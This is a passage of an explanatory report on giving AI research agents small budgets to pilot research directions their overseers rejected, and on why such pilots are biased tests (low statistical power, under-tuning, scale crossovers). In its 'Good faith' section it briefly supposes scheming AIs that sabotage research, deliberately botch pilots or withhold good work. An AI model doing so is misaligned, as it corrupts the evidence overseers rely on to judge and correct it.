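# Small exploratory budgets as biased tests of rejected AI research directions

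## What is an exploratory budget for rejected research directions?

An exploratory budget for rejected research directions is a small allowance of computing power or time that an AI system may spend on ideas its human overseers have rejected. The AI systems are language models that work as research agents, which means they read papers, propose experiments, and write and run the code. Trying some of the rejected ideas on a small scale gives the overseers some evidence about whether they were right to reject them.

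Suppose an AI researcher proposes 40 directions and its overseers decline 20 of them. They give each declined direction an exploratory budget of a few GPU-hours (a GPU is a processor used to train AI models), enough to train a small model or run a quick comparison. Three of the experiments come out well, so someone records that the AI was right in 3 of its 20 disagreements with the overseers, or 15%. That figure alone doesn't show whether most of the rejected ideas were bad, or whether many were good but needed more than a few GPU-hours to show it.

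The disagreements matter because giving the AI more freedom changes which direction is pursued only when the AI and its overseers would choose differently. So far people seem to have kept this choice for themselves. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, cites a risk assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four frontier labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports OpenAI's figures for January to August 2026, which show agents taking on more of the work across the stages of research but rarely doing high-level planning. Still, there is pressure to hand over more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The idea that a good record of disagreements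 would earn an AI a larger say is an assumption, not any lab's documented policy, but an overseer thinking about loosening control would presumably still want to see such a record.

### Why the outcomes are missing

Usually nobody learns what a rejected proposal would have produced. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty, which arises when a past decision determines which outcomes ("labels") anyone can observe.

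*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company, which D'Amour consulted for as a graduate student, that wanted to compare an AI system with the past decisions of its loan officers. When the officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but when they had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record. An AI researcher is in the same position. If it is more cautious than its overseers, the projects they fund will sooner or later show whether the caution was justified, but if it is bolder, its extra ideas go unfunded and produce no evidence of whether it was right.

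The resulting uncertainty can be very large. D'Amour, explaining a statistical framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives the width of the range within which the AI's performance relative to the humans must lie, when one group of human decision-makers supplies all the data:

width = (1 + ℓ) × Pr(humans decline and the AI would accept)

Here ℓ is the loss from wrongly refusing a case, relative to the loss from wrongly accepting one. In the example above, the AI would accept all 40 directions and the overseers declined 20, so the probability is one half. If both mistakes are equally bad, ℓ is 1 and the width is 1. The AI's error rate could then be 50 percentage points higher than the overseers' (if every declined direction would have failed) or 50 points lower (if every one would have worked).

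Chen, Li and Mao (2025) point out in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that an error rate computed only from approved cases can differ from the true rate however many cases are collected, because the factors that influenced the decision-makers may also be related to the outcome. Some of these factors are never recorded. For example, an overseer may reject a proposal because something similar failed two years ago, but write only "low priority".

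An AI researcher scored as if every rejected direction were a bad one would earn its marks by guessing its overseers' tastes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem in medicine. After a cardiac arrest, doctors sometimes withdraw life support from a comatose patient whose prospects look poor, and the patient dies. Models trained on records that list these patients as unable to recover mostly learn when doctors withdraw treatment, and learn much less about who could have recovered.

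A better remedy is for lenders to approve some loans at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) tests credit-scoring methods on data that include such a sample. Because these are real loans, the lender directly observes the outcome it cares about, which is whether the borrower repays. An exploratory budget applies a similar idea to rejected research directions but gives each one much less than full funding. This is closer to lending a rejected mortgage applicant ten dollars for a week and treating repayment as evidence about whether they would repay the mortgage.

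### What a pilot measures

Each of the small experiments is a pilot. A pilot gives a false negative when it fails but the direction would work at full scale, meaning with the model size, data and effort that people would use if the overseers adopted the direction. For instance, a training method might help only models far larger than the pilot's. A pilot gives a false positive when it succeeds but the direction would not work at full scale.

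The overseers want to know the true hit rate, the share of rejected directions that would work at full scale, but they see only the recorded hit rate, the share of pilots that someone scored as successes. In the example, the recorded hit rate is 15%. The true rate could be 5% or 40%, depending on how often pilots give false positives and false negatives.

Whether a small experiment counts as a success also depends on its pass mark. Kanke had AI agents propose small experiments and fix a pass mark for each before it ran. Four of the experiments, all proposed separately, tested whether a language model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three reviewers, themselves language models, read all four results as support for the idea. But three of the experiments had a pass mark of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a pass mark of 8 points and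 failed. A tally of successes would count the fourth experiment as a failure, even though the reviewers thought its result supported the idea.

The main worry about the arrangement is that the pilot fills in the missing outcome with a weak test, while the approved directions get a strong one. The Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety research, gives a sense of the gap. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports that each project has two fellows, each with $15,000 a month for computing, or $120,000 in total over the four months. Kanke's experiments were limited to 45 minutes of implementation on one GPU and cost about three dollars each when a single agent proposed them, including the AI's own running costs. These are different kinds of project, so the ratio should not be taken literally. Still, people who work on something for four months can fix bugs, adjust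 settings and try a second version, and an AI with a few GPU-hours mostly can't.

If 8 of the 20 funded directions succeed and 3 of the 20 pilots do, the gap between 40% and 15% reflects both the quality of the ideas and the quality of the tests. Errors in the pilots also favour the overseers, because every false negative is counted as a bad idea from the AI and a good decision by the overseers. Before the pilots, everyone could at least see that the outcomes were unknown, but people tend to rely on a success rate once they have one.

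### How noisy is a rejection?

The evidence suggests that individual judgments of research proposals are noisy. If rejections were very reliable, weak pilots would matter less because there would be few good ideas for them to miss.

The best recent evidence on AI-written proposals comes from TASTE, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the company's language models, wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 motivating questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers, working in two separate pairs, scored the proposals for each question. Each researcher scored the three proposals alone, then discussed disagreements with their partner and revised the scores. Baig and colleagues could then check whether the two pairs preferred the same proposals.

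Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences that a researcher held with "strong" confidence after the discussion, at 68% across 65 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models from these confident judgments. They kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the answers 60% of the time, and most of the others scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's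 score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The gap between 60% and 77% is stronger evidence, and it suggests that models did not yet share these researchers' preferences.

The 53% figure is the most relevant one for an AI whose proposal the overseers have just declined. It suggests that when two proposals are of similar quality, which one gets funded may depend largely on who happened to read them. The 77% figure comes from selected cases in which one judge saw a wide gap, and a typical funding decision near the cut-off is unlikely to involve one.

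The agreement figures don't show how many rejected directions are good. They would be compatible with most of the 135 proposals failing at full scale or with most of them working. The researchers compared proposals and did not accept or reject any, and Baig and colleagues did not run the proposed experiments. Before the ten researchers scored the drafts, an AI pipeline with some human review had cut them from 80 per question to 3. That probably left proposals of similar quality and made agreement harder than it would be in an unfiltered set.

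Researchers can agree and still be wrong. Suppose that one of two proposals is better, and that each of two researchers independently picks it with probability q. They then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 68% is consistent with q = 0.8, but also with q = 0.2, where both researchers are usually wrong. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because overseers who learned the field from the same papers may share a blind spot. They will then agree with each other about the ideas they misjudge, and an AI's disagreement would be most useful in those cases.

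The reasons for disagreement bear on what a pilot could settle. Baig and colleagues sorted the recorded discussions by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
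| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

An experiment can help resolve the first cause but can do little about the second. If the overseers declined a direction because they thought the question unimportant, a successful pilot does not resolve the disagreement. If they misread the proposal, asking someone to read it again is easier than running an experiment.

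Human proposals meet the same difficulty. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?*. Stable differences between reviewers, such as one being harsher than another, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation was specific to particular applications or had no identified source, so replacing the harsh reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues also caution that very high agreement may mean the reviewers are too alike to catch each other's oversights.

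Overseers may also decline a direction that they think is good. When Anthropic introduced its experiments with automated alignment researchers, it wrote that it had far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. If there is only enough money for 20 projects, overseers have to reject the 21st-best idea, however good it is. If a pilot of that idea later succeeds, the result doesn't settle a disagreement between the AI and the overseers, because they never disagreed about its merits. Counting every rejection as a disagreement mixes these cases with those in which the overseers expected the direction to fail.

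Rejections can also pile up quickly once AI systems write the proposals. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes an automated physics laboratory in which a lead AI agent rejected 75 research proposals from other agents in about 30 hours. It accepted none in the first 17 batches. A second agent then identified the recurring ideas, which accounted for 52 of the 56 earlier fresh proposals, and told the proposing agents to avoid them. The next nine proposals covered seven new directions. An AI agent made these rejections, but human overseers facing that volume would have good reason to make them too. The ban broadened the search but made it less likely that anyone would find out whether the lead agent had been wrong about the old ideas.

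### Good faith, and the lack of a direct trial

This report assumes that the AI tries in good faith to make its pilots succeed. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates the problem of evaluating research by AIs that are not working against people from the added problems of scheming AIs, which might sabotage research or withhold good work. A scheming AI could botch a pilot on purpose, so its failures would be evidence about its motives as much as its ideas. Assuming good faith removes that complication but leaves measurement error, because an honest AI can still be incompetent. It might choose bad settings for an experiment and get a failure that is no evidence about the direction.

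Nobody appears to have published a trial in which overseers reject an AI's research directions, the AI pilots them on a small budget, and the results count towards its record. A renewed search in December 2026 found only related work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents open research questions and let them run their own experiments. Kanke also mentions systems that pilot many hypotheses and run only the best supported ones in full, so the selective labels problem remains for the rest.

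Kanke's own study is the closest example. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing, and a separate AI agent attempted all of them, including those the proposing model had ranked last. About 37% met the targets set for them. The reviewers found the evidence informative in only half of the experiments that were soundly executed but missed their targets. But no overseer rejected any proposals, and no experiment went on to full scale, so the study doesn't show how many of the failures would have worked with more time and a larger model.

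## How often does a small pilot miss an idea that works?

A pilot can miss a good idea even when the idea works as well at the pilot's scale as at full scale. The AI may train too few models, so that random variation between runs hides a real improvement, or it may try too few settings and test a good method only in a bad configuration. With a budget of a few GPU-hours, either problem alone can make the pilot more likely to miss a working idea than to detect it.

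### Too few runs

Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different results because the runs use different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes random choices such as the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. To test a new method against a baseline (the existing method it would replace), an AI can train each with several seeds and compare the average scores. The power of the comparison is the chance that it detects a real improvement.

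Let d be the true improvement, n the number of seeds for each method, and σ the standard deviation of the score between seeds, which measures how much single runs typically vary. An average over n runs varies less than a single run and has standard deviation σ/√n. The difference between two such averages has standard deviation σ√(2/n), because both averages contribute noise. A common rule, the one-sided 5% test, passes the new method if its observed lead is more than 1.645 times this last figure. A method with no advantage would then pass by luck 5% of the time. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, a method with a true improvement of d passes with probability

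power = Φ( d / (σ√(2/n)) − 1.645 )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula gives these values:

| Seeds per method | Improvement of 0.5σ | Improvement of σ | Improvement of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| 3 | 15% | 34% | 79% |
| 5 | 20% | 47% | 94% |
| 10 | 30% | 72% | over 99% |
| Seeds needed for 80% power | 50 | 13 | 4 |

With one seed each, the new method has to beat the baseline by 2.3σ to pass. A method whose true lead is σ passes only 17% of the time, because it needs a lucky run, an unlucky baseline or both. With three seeds each it passes 34% of the time, so about two out of three pilots miss it. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which here takes 13 seeds for each method, or 26 training runs. Halving the true lead roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed.

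Whether an improvement of σ is worth finding depends on the measure. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), a small language model with 5.5 million parameters reached an average perplexity of 13.85 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.046. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Here σ is about 0.33% of the average, and many overseers wouldn't mind missing a gain that small. A 1% gain would be about three times σ, and the formula gives it a 68% chance of passing with one seed and 98% with three. All five runs used the same data seed, though, so the full variation between runs is probably somewhat larger.

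Some measures are much noisier than others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models learn better if they first train on artificial sequences. In models with 3 billion parameters, this raised the average score on a set of tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three different seeds, while the ordinary model's score varied by only 0.5 points between seeds. One run with the extra training and one without would have been enough to see the gain. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the same training changed the score by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, and the ordinary model's score varied by 1.6 points. An AI running a one-seed pilot on BLiMP could have reported either harm or benefit, depending on the seed.

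Human researchers also often skip repeated runs when each run is expensive. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) mentions two recent comparisons, on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in which researchers ran each method only once.

In at least one well-documented case, an improvement was unclear with a few seeds and became clear with more. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) trained vision models on computer-generated scenes while a search algorithm looked for the scenes that the model found hardest. One task was to estimate which way each part of a surface faces. Over five seeds, the worst error the researchers could find in their models averaged 27 degrees, compared with 37 to 51 degrees for models from four existing training methods. Despite the apparently large gain, three of the four comparisons were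 not statistically significant. Their p-values, which give the chance of a gap at least this large between equally good methods, were 0.056, 0.15 and 0.15. One of the five runs went badly, with a worst error of 44 degrees.

Nugent and Deng then repeated the experiment with 15 seeds. The new method cut the worst error by a factor of 1.62 relative to the stronger form of standard training, almost the same as the factor of 1.63 in the first experiment. All four comparisons were now significant, with a largest p-value of 0.002. They calculated that their original test had a power of only about 0.3.

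The new method was also less stable than the four existing ones. In the first experiment, its worst error had a standard deviation of 11 degrees between seeds, compared with 3 degrees or less for the others. The formula above assumes that both methods are equally noisy, so its estimates will be too optimistic for a new method that sometimes fails to train properly. Nugent and Deng had good reason to persist, because their method had beaten every rival on three other tasks. An AI that had spent its whole exploratory budget on the five-seed test would probably have recorded a failure.

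### Noise that is hard to measure

The calculation so far has treated σ as known, but a pilot usually has to estimate it from the same few runs. With three seeds for each method, the standard solution is a t-test, which accounts for this uncertainty by raising the threshold from 1.645 to 2.13 estimated standard deviations of the difference. For an improvement of σ, this lowers the power from 34% to about 27%. With one seed for each method, the pilot can't estimate the noise, so the AI has to use an estimate from earlier experiments or guess.

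Estimates from three seeds can be badly wrong. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied errors in a memory store that an AI agent writes for itself, with several runs for each seed. With three seeds, the choice of seed seemed to explain 2.0% of the variation in results. With nine seeds the figure was 68.8%, and with 53 it was 67.6%. The 15 runs from the first three seeds therefore gave about as much information as four independent runs, but a researcher who saw only those 15 would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered and that 15 runs were enough.

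Error bars also tend to leave out the variation between training runs. Researchers often report only how much a score would change with a different set of questions of the same size, which is easy to calculate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives this figure as 3.4 percentage points either way for its own test. Retraining a model with the same recipe and new seeds produced variation about twice as large. The paper's earlier comparisons between recipes had ignored this variation, and some of the differences it had reported were too small for its method to detect.

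Adding test questions doesn't reduce this kind of noise, since the questions all go to the same trained model. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compared methods for training a model on its own outputs, and two more training seeds reversed the result from the first. To save money, an AI may train only one model and test it very thoroughly. It would then have a precise measurement of that model but little evidence about the method that produced it.

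### Why a failed test is weak evidence

"No significant difference" means that the observed lead was too small to rule out luck, not that the methods are equally good. If a pilot with three seeds for each method finds the same average score for both, and σ is known, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) runs from −1.6σ to +1.6σ. The true improvement could therefore be larger than σ, the size of improvement that the pilot had only a one-in-three chance of detecting.

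*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes the problem in an experiment on people's physiological responses, where "failure of the measurement and absence of the effect produce the same number". The experiment found no effect in individuals, although its positive controls, which check that the measurement can detect a response known to exist, had worked. The researchers found that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible individual effect only after they calculated the statistical power. An AI's pilot can go wrong in the same way. The code runs, the baseline reproduces its usual score and the new method shows no gain, but the experiment had little chance of detecting one.

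A null result can be strong evidence if the experiment is precise enough. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* argues that one modification of a training method brings no gain, and supports this with the largest improvement its 95% intervals allow. The modification could lower the loss (the model's prediction error) by at most 0.0049 at the smallest of three training budgets, and by at most 0.0003 at the largest. Overseers can use those numbers to decide whether so small a gain would be worth having. If the record were only "pilot failed", they couldn't distinguish this result from one based on three noisy runs.

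### Guidance from clinical trials

Guidance for medical researchers mostly advises against using small pilots to find out whether a treatment works. *Pilot Studies*, from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), reserves pilots for the question "Can I do this?" rather than "Does this intervention work?" A pilot can show whether researchers are able to recruit patients, keep them in the study and deliver the treatment as planned. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016), which extends a widely used set of reporting standards to pilot trials, also recommends against formal tests of effectiveness because a pilot will usually have too little power. It suggests deciding in advance what would lead the researchers to go ahead with the main trial, go ahead with changes, or stop.

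Kraemer and colleagues (2006), in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations*, argue that researchers who use a pilot to decide whether a study is worth doing and how large to make it will most likely abandon worthwhile studies and make the remaining ones too small. The remaining studies tend to be too small because a treatment is more likely to get through if the pilot happened to overestimate its effect, and researchers then plan a trial just large enough to detect the inflated effect. Kraemer and colleagues also say there are many excellent reasons to run pilots.

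How often a pilot leads to the wrong decision depends heavily on the pass mark. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, reports simulations by Westlund and Stuart in which researchers went ahead if the pilot's estimate exceeded the smallest effect that would matter to patients. They wrongly stopped after 19% of pilots when the true effect was twice that minimum, and wrongly went ahead after 19% when the treatment had no effect. Sim also simulated 20 pilots, each with 34 participants, of a treatment whose true effect was two and a half times the minimum. If researchers required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above the minimum, they would stop after 9 of the 20 pilots. If they required only that the interval include an effect of at least the minimum, they would go ahead after all 20.

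Some statisticians would keep the significance test but make it easier to pass. *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* cites a survey in which 21 of 26 pilot studies tested for significance despite the advice against it. It also cites proposals to let 20% or 25% of useless treatments through at this stage instead of 5%. In the machine-learning example, a 20% threshold raises the chance of detecting an improvement of σ from 17% to 45% with one seed, and from 34% to 65% with three. If the AI passes any method that scores higher than the baseline, it detects the improvement 76% of the time with one seed, but it also passes half of all useless methods. A looser threshold makes more sense when a larger experiment will follow and weed out the mistakes than when the pilot's result goes straight into the AI's record.

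The medical advice only partly applies here. A clinical pilot normally prepares for a larger trial that researchers already hope to run, whereas the pilot of a rejected direction may be the only test it ever gets, so a false negative does more harm. But an AI can train a very small model dozens of times far more easily than a clinical team can recruit dozens more patients. The objection to testing effectiveness in a pilot is mainly an objection to small samples, and running 13 or more seeds partly answers it, at least at the scale tested.

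NCCIH also cautions that researchers running a pilot often don't yet know the best way to deliver the treatment. If the pilot fails, they can't tell whether the treatment doesn't work or they applied it wrongly, and running more seeds would not resolve this.

### Too little tuning

In machine learning, applying a method wrongly often means choosing bad hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far the model's weights move at each step. Training may collapse if the learning rate is much too high, and the model barely learns if it is much too low. Running a badly configured method with more seeds only measures its poor performance more precisely.

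Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning small models need. They were looking for scaling laws, formulas that predict how the loss falls as models and their training data grow. Earlier researchers had found such laws unreliable in models with fewer than about 100 million parameters, and many had concluded that useful experiments must be large. Lourie and colleagues trained language models at seven sizes from 4 million to 268 million parameters. At each of the four smallest sizes, they tried more than 800 random combinations of seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the batch size (how much text is processed before each update) and the weight decay (how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero). They fitted scaling laws to the best results from these four sizes and checked the predictions against the larger models.

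They then repeated the fit as if they had tried fewer combinations. With 4 configurations at each size, there was no sign of a scaling law. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clearly visible but predicted the larger models poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Other choices that researchers had argued about, such as how to count a model's parameters, made much less difference. So the earlier doubts about small models were at least partly the same kind of miss, in which too little tuning hid a real regularity.

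The reason is that good settings are rarer in small models. Lourie and colleagues counted a configuration as near-optimal if its loss came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable at that size (bits per character is a measure of how poorly a model predicts text). At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations met this standard, and at 134 million parameters 28.1% did. If a share q of configurations is good, the chance that at least one of k random tries is good is

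1 − (1 − q)^k

Four tries therefore find a good configuration about 28% of the time at 4 million parameters and 73% of the time at 134 million. Reaching 73% with the smaller model takes 16 tries. Those 16 runs still use far less compute than four runs of the larger model, because one run at 134 million parameters uses about as much compute as 1,024 runs at 4 million.

A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU, so a few GPU-hours might cover only a handful of configurations. With about that many, Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law at all. A thorough pilot of 256 configurations would use only 1/256 as much compute as a single training run of a billion-parameter model, but it could still take more than a hundred GPU-hours, far more than the few given to the AI in the earlier example.

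The 28% figure is pessimistic because the random search covered very wide ranges, with learning rates that differed by a factor of up to 10,000. An experienced researcher working on a familiar model would start much closer to a good value. But the figure is also too generous, because many useful improvements are much smaller than 0.1 bits per character. Suppose an AI already knows roughly which settings work, so that every try lands within 0.1 of the best loss and is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Suppose also that its new method is truly better than a fully tuned baseline by 0.01, and ignore seed noise. The new method then comes out ahead only if at least one try lands in the best tenth of the range, which happens 34% of the time with 4 tries and 81% of the time with 16.

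The number of runs a pilot needs also depends on how many hyperparameters matter. Lourie and colleagues estimate an effective number of hyperparameters, which can be much smaller than the number being tuned because some hardly affect the result near the optimum. This effective number falls towards one as models grow. In their example, two hyperparameters matter and 100 random runs bring the loss to a certain distance from the best possible. Getting equally close would take about 14 runs if only one mattered and about 858 if three did. The calculation ignores seed noise and assumes that the range of losses is otherwise the same, but it shows that a pilot could need many more runs if a new method adds even one sensitive setting.

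A pilot can also have both too few runs and too little tuning. Suppose a pilot tries four configurations of a new method on a 4-million-parameter model, then compares the best one with the baseline using three new seeds for each. If it has a 28% chance of finding a good configuration and then a 34% chance of detecting an improvement of σ, it succeeds about 10% of the time. With 20 configurations and 13 seeds for each method (46 runs in total), the chance of success rises to about 66%. These numbers are only illustrative, because they combine figures from different settings and assume that a badly configured method never passes. But they suggest that a pilot of about ten runs could miss most of the modest improvements it tests.

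### A design that was harder to tune

Lourie and colleagues applied their approach to an old question about where to put normalization layers in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network within a manageable range. The original 2017 design placed them after each processing step (post-norm), which made training delicate. In 2018 other researchers moved them before each step (pre-norm). Researchers in a 2019 study preferred pre-norm in most settings but found post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of training data. A theoretical analysis settled the question only in 2020, by showing why pre-norm makes early training more stable.

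For the new comparison, Lourie and colleagues tried 128 pre-norm configurations at each of three model sizes (4, 34 and 134 million parameters). Because they expected post-norm to be harder to tune, they gave it 511 configurations at the smallest size, 512 at the middle size and 128 at the largest. Pre-norm still did better across the sizes they tested, and its good configurations became much more common as the models grew. Good post-norm configurations became only slightly more common, and even at the larger sizes many post-norm configurations clustered around the same poor loss.

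The comparison left open whether post-norm is the better design for very large models. When the researchers fitted a separate lower limit on the loss for each design, the curves had post-norm overtaking pre-norm beyond the sizes they had tested, but when they assumed a common limit, pre-norm stayed ahead. They gave the crossing little weight because small errors grow quickly when such curves are extended. They recommended pre-norm, arguing that even a design that is better in theory is "worse in practice if we cannot find good hyperparameters".

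Suppose pre-norm had been the standard design and an AI had proposed post-norm as a new direction. A pilot with four configurations and a small model would probably have failed, and post-norm would have been recorded as an idea that does not work. Yet the first transformers used post-norm and worked well enough to change the field. The failure would have been good evidence that post-norm is hard to tune, but much weaker evidence about how well it performs once tuned.

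### Why unfamiliar directions may suffer more

Under-tuning probably hurts an unfamiliar direction more than it hurts the baseline. This is an inference, because Lourie and colleagues did not compare new ideas with established ones. Many people have improved the baseline's default settings over years of use, so an AI that runs the baseline once with those defaults benefits from their tuning. A new method may need a different learning rate, and it may have settings of its own for which nobody has published a sensible range.

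Giving both methods the same number of tries therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. Four tries near a well-known optimum are much more likely to find a good setting than four tries spread across a range that might be a thousand times too wide. The surrounding code can add to the baseline's advantage, since earlier researchers will have chosen the training schedule, the model's shape and even the test to suit it.

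The disadvantage should be smallest for directions that change little. An AI that proposes a slightly different way to filter the training data can probably keep the baseline's learning rate and lose almost nothing, but one that proposes a new kind of training algorithm may have to search for good settings from scratch. Overseers are presumably also more likely to reject the more unusual proposals, so the same exploratory budget would give the weakest test to the ideas they and the AI disagree about most.

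An AI might tune better than random search, because it can read how people configured similar methods, watch the loss during training and stop hopeless runs early. The percentages above would then understate its chances. But its knowledge of what usually works comes mostly from established methods, so its tuning may help the baseline at least as much as the new direction.

### Is heavy tuning a fair reason to fail?

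One reply is that a method that needs a lot of tuning should be rejected. Tuning costs money, and hardly anyone can afford to train hundreds of models at full scale to find the right settings. A delicate method may also stop working when the data or model changes. On this view, overseers are sensible to prefer the method that works on the first attempt, and a pilot with only four tries roughly measures how easy each method is to use. Lourie and colleagues argue for pre-norm partly on these grounds.

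The reply is right about methods that remain difficult at full scale, but it is less convincing when the difficulty belongs mainly to small models. In their main experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that good configurations were more than three times as common at 134 million parameters as at 4 million, and they expect settings found on small models to need only slight adjustment on larger ones. For such a method, most of the tuning happens in the pilot. This work is also largely done only once, because others can copy the settings that work. In a four-try pilot, the new method's whole search has to fit within those four tries, while the baseline uses settings that other people found long ago.

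An AI could test which case applies by trying a few dozen configurations at each of two model sizes. If good settings become much more common in the larger model, as they did for pre-norm, the tuning trouble in the pilot is a weak reason to reject the method. If many configurations stay stuck at a poor loss, as they did for post-norm, the overseers can fairly count the difficulty against it.

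## When do small-scale results mispredict full-scale results?

A pilot with plenty of seeds and careful tuning can still mispredict the full-scale result, because the benefit of a direction can change with scale. A larger model, more training data or a longer training run may affect a new method and the baseline differently. If the method really is worse than the baseline at the pilot's scale, extra seeds only make the AI more confident that it doesn't work.

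A method may lose at small scale but win at large scale, which makes the pilot a false negative. Its advantage at small scale may shrink or disappear as the model grows, which can make the pilot a false positive. Its rank may also change during a single training run, so that the result depends on when the AI stops to compare.

### How two curves cross

The simplest scaling law is a power law, loss = a × c^(−b). Here c is the compute, counted in multiples of the pilot's compute, a is the loss at the pilot's scale, and b sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Suppose the baseline follows 3.0 × c^(−0.05) and a new method follows 3.3 × c^(−0.06). The new method starts with a higher loss but improves slightly faster:

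| Compute (pilot = 1) | Baseline loss | New method's loss | New method compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 10% worse |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.50 | 5% worse |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 1.90 | 0.3% worse |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1.65 | 2% better |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 4% better |

The curves cross where c^0.01 = 1.1, so c = 1.1^100, or about 13,800 times the pilot's compute. If the training data grow in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of model size, so the curves cross at a model about 117 times larger than the pilot's. If the pilot used 4 million parameters, the new method would overtake the baseline at around 470 million, which is still a small language model.

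These numbers are invented, and the crossing point is extremely sensitive to them. With the same two exponents, a method that starts 1% behind catches up at less than 3 times the pilot's compute, one that starts 5% behind at about 130 times, and one that starts 20% behind at about 83 million times. Changing the new method's exponent from 0.060 to 0.058 would move the crossing point from 13,800 times the pilot's compute to about 149,000 times, and changing it to 0.062 would move the crossing point to about 2,800 times. The exponent can't be estimated from a pilot at a single size.

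Real curves also flatten towards a floor, a level of loss that no amount of compute removes, and at very large scale the comparison depends mostly on which method has the lower floor. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves were similar near the data but had widely different floors. So crossing curves explain how an accurate pilot can mislead, but they are a weak defence of any particular failed method, because someone who likes the method can nearly always draw a curve in which it eventually wins.

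### A feature that needed more data

*Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a small experiment would have rejected a useful idea. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to recommend films. The model was given the films a person had watched and rated, and had to pick the next one from a list of 100. The researchers scored it by how often the right film was among its top ten choices.

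The researchers tried adding each film's genre to the prompt. This made the recommendations worse when they trained the model on a small part of the data, but clearly better when they trained it on all of it. The model was the same size in both cases, so a pilot that uses the full-size model can still mispredict the full-scale result if it trains on less data.

A larger pilot using half the data would have given a more conclusive result in this case. But Chen and colleagues point out that nobody could have known this in advance, because different kinds of change gave different signals at small scales. They also found that the genres made recommendations worse in models from another family, Qwen. At full scale, a direction can therefore work in one model and fail in another.

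A likely reason for the crossing is that longer prompts make the task harder from the start, while the model needs many examples before it learns to use the genres. Something similar may have happened with the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters). Adding the genres made its prompts about 30% longer and its results much worse. The researchers suspect that the model was too small to take in the extra information, but they did not test this.

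They report that crossings were common, in both directions, when they added features to recommendation models, but they don't give a rate. They tried more than 40 changes across three types of recommendation model, and they propose a way to predict full-scale effects from several small runs. The gains from useful changes tended to be small. For one type of model, the six successful examples they list raised the share of correct top-ten recommendations by 0.4% to 1.0%. When two methods are that close, even a slight difference in how they scale can reverse their order.

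### Gains that shrink as models grow

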